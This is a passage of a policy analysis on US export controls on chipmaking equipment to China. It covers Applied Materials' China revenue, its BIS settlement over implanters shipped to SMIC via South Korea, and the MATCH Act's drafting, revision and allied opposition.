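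The Select Committee's data are the best available on gains by Japanese and Dutch firms. In fiscal 2024, the three US toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese customers that were on a US restricted list at the time of sale. Tokyo Electron sold such customers $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion, and the two companies' combined sales to them had more than tripled since 2022. However, ASML's sales are mostly lithography machines, which Applied doesn't make. Only the Tokyo Electron figure could include much backfilling, and the committee's data can't show which of those orders an American firm would otherwise have won.

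The trend for the American firms is less certain. The committee says in its main text that their sales to restricted customers fell 56 percent from 2022 to 2024, but a footnote describes the same sales as roughly steady, with growth of 16 percent. The footnote is probably wrong, because the text also has these sales falling from 3.4 to 1.5 percent of worldwide revenue, which matches the 56 percent fall. Applied's part of the data may exaggerate the fall, because the company counted sales to any firm listed by November 2024, even if the firm was not on a list at the time of the sale. This may have inflated the 2022 starting point.

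Lam's figures show how a control on specific customers can lose some of its effect. Its sales to customers already under restriction fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to all customers on the lists by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee suspected that new Chinese firms had taken the place of the restricted ones. A toolmaker that loses a listed customer may make up some of the lost sales with an unlisted one, which makes both the cost to the American firm and the effect on China smaller than one would expect from the Entity List.

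### What Applied's China percentage can and can't show

Applied received 36 percent of its revenue from China in fiscal 2024, the same share as ASML. KLA received 41 percent, Lam 42 percent and Tokyo Electron 44 percent, according to the committee's press release, *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025).

Applied's percentage then fell. China provided 35 percent of total revenue in the third quarter of fiscal 2025 and 28 percent a year later, which looks like a large loss of business. But total revenue rose from about $7.3 billion to $9.12 billion over the same period:

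- Third quarter of fiscal 2025: 35 percent of $7.3 billion is about $2.56 billion from China.
- Third quarter of fiscal 2026: 28 percent of $9.12 billion is about $2.55 billion from China.

Sales to China were flat, within the rounding error of the percentages. Revenue from everywhere else rose about 38 percent, from $4.7 billion to $6.6 billion, which accounts for the entire fall in China's share. A falling share therefore doesn't prove that Applied lost business in China. ASML's China share also fell, from 36 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in the first quarter of 2025, although US rules don't restrict most of its exports.

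Record revenue doesn't refute the claim of lost share either. Market share in China is Applied's sales there divided by everything Chinese factories bought, and Applied's accounts include only its own sales. If Chinese factories had spent a hypothetical $10 billion in the first of these quarters, Applied's $2.55 billion would have been about 26 percent of the market. The same sales would be about 20 percent if spending then rose to $12.5 billion, and 30 percent if it fell to $8.5 billion.

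Applied says it kept its share wherever it could still sell, but it probably lost share of the Chinese market as a whole. Its finance chief estimated that trade restrictions affected more than a fifth of that market in fiscal 2025. If a fifth of a market is closed to a supplier, 20 percent of the rest is only 16 percent of the whole. The estimate doesn't show whether the lost business went to Tokyo Electron, to Naura or to nobody.

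The US toolmakers' combined figures show no collapse in China sales. The committee's percentages imply that the three sold roughly $19 billion to $22 billion there in fiscal 2024, and they booked $19 billion in fiscal 2025. The growth that Reinsch and colleagues reported for Naura and its main domestic rival, AMEC, is from 2023, when Naura's total revenue rose about 50 percent and AMEC's sales rose 32 percent. A proper test for 2025 and 2026 would compare all these suppliers' China sales with total Chinese spending, quarter by quarter, but neither CSIS study covers those years.

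### The SMIC shipments

Applied's dealings with SMIC provide a different kind of evidence, because investigators obtained the company's internal emails. The account below follows BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), which settled the case. The case concerned ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Applied built the implanters' main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts.

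SMIC bought 180 machines from Applied between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion. In spring 2020, Applied's trade compliance group began planning for possible restrictions on SMIC and other customers. Under Applied's "dual-build" process, workers in Gloucester would partly build the modules for an order and ship them, with the remaining parts, to an Applied subsidiary in South Korea. Workers there would finish and test the modules, then send them to China.

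On 25 September 2020 BIS told Applied by letter that it needed a licence to send SMIC certain items, including the implanters. The next day a manager told staff to "go into hyper drive" on Korea. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December. Applied sought licences to ship from Gloucester, but sped up the Korean plan while it waited. Between March 2021 and June 2022 it sent SMIC equipment for 54 implanters through Korea without a licence. BIS also charged it with two attempted shipments, in November 2020 and July 2022, which brought the total value to about $126 million.

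Applied's compliance staff believed that the Korean work made the machines foreign. They applied a test of "substantial transformation", which is met when work in a second country turns a product into something new, and they gave great weight to the hours of labour in Korea. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block when an order passed their checklist.

BIS answered that the test belongs to customs law and is not in the export regulations. It said the equipment remained American after assembly and testing in Korea because production had begun in the United States on an order from SMIC and nearly all the parts had come from Gloucester. Applied had also relied on the *de minimis* rule, which exempts many foreign-made goods if controlled American content makes up no more than 25 percent of their value. BIS said the rule could not apply because the equipment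 was not foreign-made.

In the settlement of February 2026, Applied admitted the conduct and agreed to these terms:

- a penalty of $252.5 million, twice the value of the shipments
- two internal audits of its China exports, covering 2026 and 2027, with the results going to BIS
- a three-year ban on exporting, which BIS suspended and will waive if the company pays and completes the audits on time
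- continued staff training and an anonymous reporting line

The penalty was the legal maximum and the second-highest BIS had ever imposed, according to a BIS press release. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer worked for Applied. Applied Materials attributed the shipments to a "misunderstanding of the applicability" of the regulations. BIS's order partly supports this, since it describes the staff's legal view as mistaken and doesn't accuse them of knowing it was wrong. The company's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) confirmed that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their inquiries without action, but that isn't a finding that Applied acted in good faith.

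The case doesn't disprove Applied's policy arguments, and the emails support one of them, that foreign rivals could supply similar equipment. In January 2021 a manager wrote that SMIC had "several of our competitors knocking on their door". BIS itself concluded that Applied knew foreign rivals could quickly produce most of what it sold to SMIC. Because the emails were internal, they are better evidence of what Applied believed than a trade group's submission. Applied also had a lot to lose, since the implanters brought in $112 million to $150 million a year and losing SMIC altogether would have cost it more than $1 billion a year.

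The case also shows how a control that depends on where a machine comes from can push work out of the United States. Allen found the same pattern in legal sales, on a much larger scale. US toolmakers' sales to China were about 1.1 times the value of the equipment exported there from the United States in 2016, and 3.1 times by 2024.

Licensing delays seem to have troubled Applied more than denials did. The Select Committee reviewed 262 license applications by two unnamed toolmakers to supply SMIC and its affiliates from 2021 to 2024. BIS had approved 149 and denied 27, and the other 86 were pending or had been sent back without a decision.

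Other evidence in the order supports the case for controls. SMIC's leaders urged Applied to ship the implanters as soon as possible because the wait for them was holding up the expansion of a Beijing factory. If rivals could have delivered equally good machines at once, SMIC would have had less reason to press Applied. An interruption in 2021 would probably have slowed SMIC for at least a while, but Applied kept delivering, so the case can't show how long a replacement would have taken.

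## How the toolmakers pressed Washington to bind Dutch and Japanese rivals

In 2021 Applied's managers worried that unrestricted competitors would take over its business with SMIC. Five years later, members of Congress made much the same complaint in arguing for the MATCH Act, a bill to hold Dutch and Japanese toolmakers to American rules. The bill offered the equal treatment the industry had asked for, but its first version would also have closed more of the Chinese market to American toolmakers.

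### How the rules differ

US controls differ most from Dutch and Japanese ones on servicing. US toolmakers may not maintain machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan let their companies do so, even on machines they can no longer sell there, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk. Tokyo Electron can therefore calibrate its etchers and replace their worn parts in a factory where Applied can't service its own deposition tools.

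Chipmaking equipment needs constant servicing, so ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' factories. According to ChinaTalk, this work brings in up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income. That figure probably covers servicing worldwide, not just in China, since ASML expects all its Chinese business to provide only about 20 percent of its 2026 sales.

The gap exists because the United States acted first, in October 2022, and then asked its allies to follow. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts how the Biden administration negotiated controls with other important semiconductor countries. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. That September, the Netherlands began requiring them for some deposition tools and for certain deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, ASML's second most advanced type of lithography machine. The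 Netherlands had already kept ASML's most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, out of China.

When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands. The exemption gave the two governments time to tighten their own controls, but it also meant the rule did not apply to Tokyo Electron.

### What the companies told officials

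The published requests for allied controls come mostly from trade groups. In January 2021 SEMI told the incoming Commerce Secretary that multilateral controls "create a level playing field". In November 2024 SIA told BIS that US controls should be "aligned and implemented in a multilateral manner". Karen Freifeld of Reuters wrote in April 2026 that US equipment makers themselves had argued the playing field was still not level. She names no company and describes no meeting, so her article is weak evidence of what Applied itself asked for.

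The most detailed account of private lobbying concerns a different request. *How U.S. Firms Battled a Government Crackdown*, Ana Swanson's December 2024 investigation for The New York Times, describes a meeting in Washington that spring. The Biden administration was considering a ban on equipment sales to three Chinese companies that it had linked to Huawei. Applied, KLA and Lam objected that the three were a major source of revenue. According to two government officials, the toolmakers said they had already earned $6 billion from these customers and planned to sell them billions more. The argument stunned US officials, and the administration rejected it in the December 2024 rules.

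The New York Times attributes the argument to the three toolmakers together. Its account of the meeting doesn't give Applied's share of the $6 billion or the years in which the companies earned it. The article draws on more than a dozen current and former officials, most of them anonymous. Officials who wanted the ban had reason to emphasize the money and may have left out any warning that Tokyo Electron would take the orders.

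If the account is accurate, the companies' private case in 2024 rested on revenue, which is a reason to keep selling even if a control would work. The trade groups SEMI and SIA instead argued publicly that unilateral controls fail because China can buy elsewhere. The two positions are broadly compatible commercially, since a toolmaker would rather keep a Chinese customer but, if it has to lose one, would rather its rivals lost it too.

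### The MATCH Act as introduced

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in the House on 2 April 2026 with ten cosponsors from both parties. Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer introduced the Senate version on 13 April (U.S. Senate, 2026).

The bill's sponsors presented it partly as help for American companies. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), from Rep. Michael Baumgartner's office, quotes Ricketts as saying the existing arrangement "puts American companies last". Several other sponsors spoke of a level playing field. SEMI had used that phrase in 2021, but it is too common to show that the sponsors got it from the industry.

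The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), set out these steps:

1. The Commerce and State Departments, working with Defense and Energy, list the covered equipment and factories within 60 days.
2. From the day the bill becomes law, they negotiate with allied supplier countries for matching controls on sales and servicing.
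3. By day 150 they either certify to Congress that every ally has matched the controls or name the countries that have not. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking verifiable steps.
4. If they can't certify, they extend US controls to equipment exported from the countries they have named.

Step 4 relies on a very broad claim of jurisdiction. For covered items, the bill lowers the *de minimis* threshold for American content from 25 percent to zero. It also covers any machine containing a chip that American technology or equipment presumably helped to produce, which would include almost every modern chipmaking tool. Commerce could also restrict components, such as the lasers in ASML's DUV machines. One of the main suppliers of those lasers is Cymer, an American company that ASML owns.

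The bill covers equipment that no "country of concern" (chiefly China) makes in high volume and to the market leader's standard. The original version required the list to include four kinds: DUV immersion lithography, cryogenic etching (which etches at very low temperatures), cobalt deposition, and the deposition and etching tools that make vertical connections through silicon. The last two are close to Applied's main business.

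It also covered every factory of SMIC, Changxin Memory Technologies (CXMT), YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong, every Chinese toolmaker, and any firm with a joint venture or research agreement with one of them. The agencies would have to refuse all servicing there. Existing foreign-owned factories in China were exempt.

### The April revision

According to Freifeld, the April bill upset the industry at home and abroad because it went well beyond pressing allies to align, adding new countrywide and company-wide restrictions. One expert called it a "runaway train". By 16 April Baumgartner had a narrower version. He offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) for the House Foreign Affairs Committee's vote on 22 April. The committee advanced the bill that day, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

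| Provision | As introduced | April substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Sales to covered factories | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered factories | Licence required, always refused | Licence required, no policy of refusal |
| Cryogenic etching tools | Named | Not named |
| SMIC, CXMT and YMTC | All factories | Factories already under US restrictions, and others making advanced chips |
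| Huawei and Hua Hong | All factories | Not named; factories making advanced chips still covered |
| Chinese toolmakers | Covered | Covered |

The removal of cryogenic etching got the most attention, but it may have changed little. Lam and Tokyo Electron make these tools, and Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* noted that existing export controls already kept Chinese chipmakers from getting them. The substitute still covers any equipment that needs a US or allied licence for China and faces a presumption of denial. If cryogenic etchers meet that test, they remain covered without being named. Freifeld's report does not identify which companies asked for the change, nor does it connect the change to Applied.

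The narrower list of factories probably mattered more to the American companies. The first version would have stopped them from supplying plants they could still do business with, such as SMIC and Hua Hong factories making older chips. The substitute mostly extends existing restrictions on US toolmakers to all others. It keeps a countrywide restriction on DUV immersion machines, which come mainly from ASML.

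Two clauses that the first version lacked also favour the US toolmakers. One bars any deadline extension that would harm the technology leadership of American companies relative to allied ones. The other says that the Act does not direct agencies to adopt controls that allies do not match, though it doesn't forbid them to do so. The Commerce Department sent the US toolmakers its Hua Hong letters in about the same week that Hua Hong's name was removed from the bill.

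### What the bill would do for Applied

The MATCH Act would not restore any of Applied's lost sales, but it would stop Tokyo Electron from supplying the factories that Applied can't supply today. Applied would gain only relative to its competitor, which would have less Chinese revenue to spend on research and less practice with Chinese customers.

Chinese toolmakers could take some of that business instead. ChinaTalk judges them at or near the level that advanced chips require in etching and deposition, though they may work more slowly and could not replace all of Tokyo Electron's machines at once. China is furthest behind in lithography, so the bill would affect it mostly through the restrictions on ASML. In Applied's own field, matching controls might help Naura and AMEC.

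Experts disagree about how much the servicing rules would hurt Chinese factories. Some told ChinaTalk that the machines would stop working within a year. ChinaTalk doubted this, because most of the engineers who service them there are Chinese and could keep doing the work for someone else. Parts would be harder to get, especially lasers for lithography machines, although Beijing RSLaser might supply a substitute.

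Softening the servicing ban to a licence requirement also makes the result less certain for the American companies. The gap they complain about would remain if Washington granted ASML's applications freely, but the requirement could work much like a ban if Washington let them pile up, as happened to Applied's own export applications in 2025.

The lobbying filings in which Applied, SEMI and SIA name the bill don't record whether they support it. The sponsors' April announcement included endorsements from eight outside supporters, most of them at think tanks and none from a toolmaker or a chip trade association. SEMI's and SIA's statements in favour of multilateral controls predate the bill and aren't endorsements of it. Both groups wanted allied governments to agree to controls, whereas the bill provides for imposing them if the governments refuse.

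The reaction Freifeld describes suggests that the American industry wanted its rivals restricted without new limits on its own sales. The April substitute comes much closer to that than the original did. It is probably better for Applied than the present rules, at least in the short run. But it would give foreign toolmakers a reason to remove American parts, and it would make today's restrictions harder for a president to lift.

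If Congress wrote the equipment controls into law, a president would have much less freedom to trade them away in talks with Beijing. Both House versions of the bill expire after five years, however, so ChinaTalk's description of such controls as almost immutable is an overstatement.

### The allies' objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington deciding what a Dutch company may export. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, seemed mostly irritated after meeting his American counterpart in Washington in June 2026, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). His trip was the second by Dutch ministers over the MATCH Act in a short period. In November the government formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*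 (2026). It told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, then called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026). The Dutch parliament wrote directly to Congress, arguing that Washington risked undermining the technological lead it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

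ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to a Reuters report relayed by Zhang (2026) in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in Chinese state media. SIA made a similar argument to BIS in 2023 and 2024, and ASML has the same kind of commercial interest in it. JPMorgan estimated that the proposed controls could cut ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to 葉 (2026) in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, a Taiwanese news report. The report also quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that allies should settle export controls by discussion and not impose them on one another.

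The sponsors reply that there has already been enough time for discussion. American officials have been asking for matching controls since 2022, and Chinese factories have used that time to buy equipment. Ricketts argues that keeping advanced equipment out of China is necessary to hold back its domestic chip industry. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who endorsed the bill, defended its approach of trying partnership before extraterritorial controls.

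A plan like the sponsors' has failed before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk thinks the comparison is limited, because Europe then saw the pipeline as vital to its energy supply, whereas the MATCH Act threatens the income of particular companies. It also notes that the Dutch and Japanese have tacitly accepted the foreign direct product rule as a way to stop smugglers from moving banned tools through third countries. But accepting American help against smuggling is very different from accepting American control over ASML's legal sales, and the Dutch response in November suggests that the government agrees.

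### Into the defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. By July 2026 there was a move to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, to the defence bill. China denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

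The last obstacle to adding the three measures was Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them when Scott signalled his support for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 4 December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the combined package could appear within days.

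According to Faisal, the version going into the package gives allies the original 150 days rather than the April substitute's 240. It keeps the softer rule on servicing, under which ASML would need US permission to maintain restricted machines in China. Which Chinese factories it covers would matter most for Applied's sales, but that is hard to say until the text is public.

The White House has distanced itself somewhat from the bill. According to 葉's report, a senior European official said that when the EU raised its concerns, the White House answered only that the bill was Congress's initiative. That may help the administration, which can tell both Beijing and The Hague that it does not control the decision.

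As of 5 December the MATCH Act was not law. Both chambers still had to pass the final defence bill, which they planned to do before the year-end recess, and the president had to sign it. If he signed in the last week of December, the allies' 150 days would run out in late May 2027.
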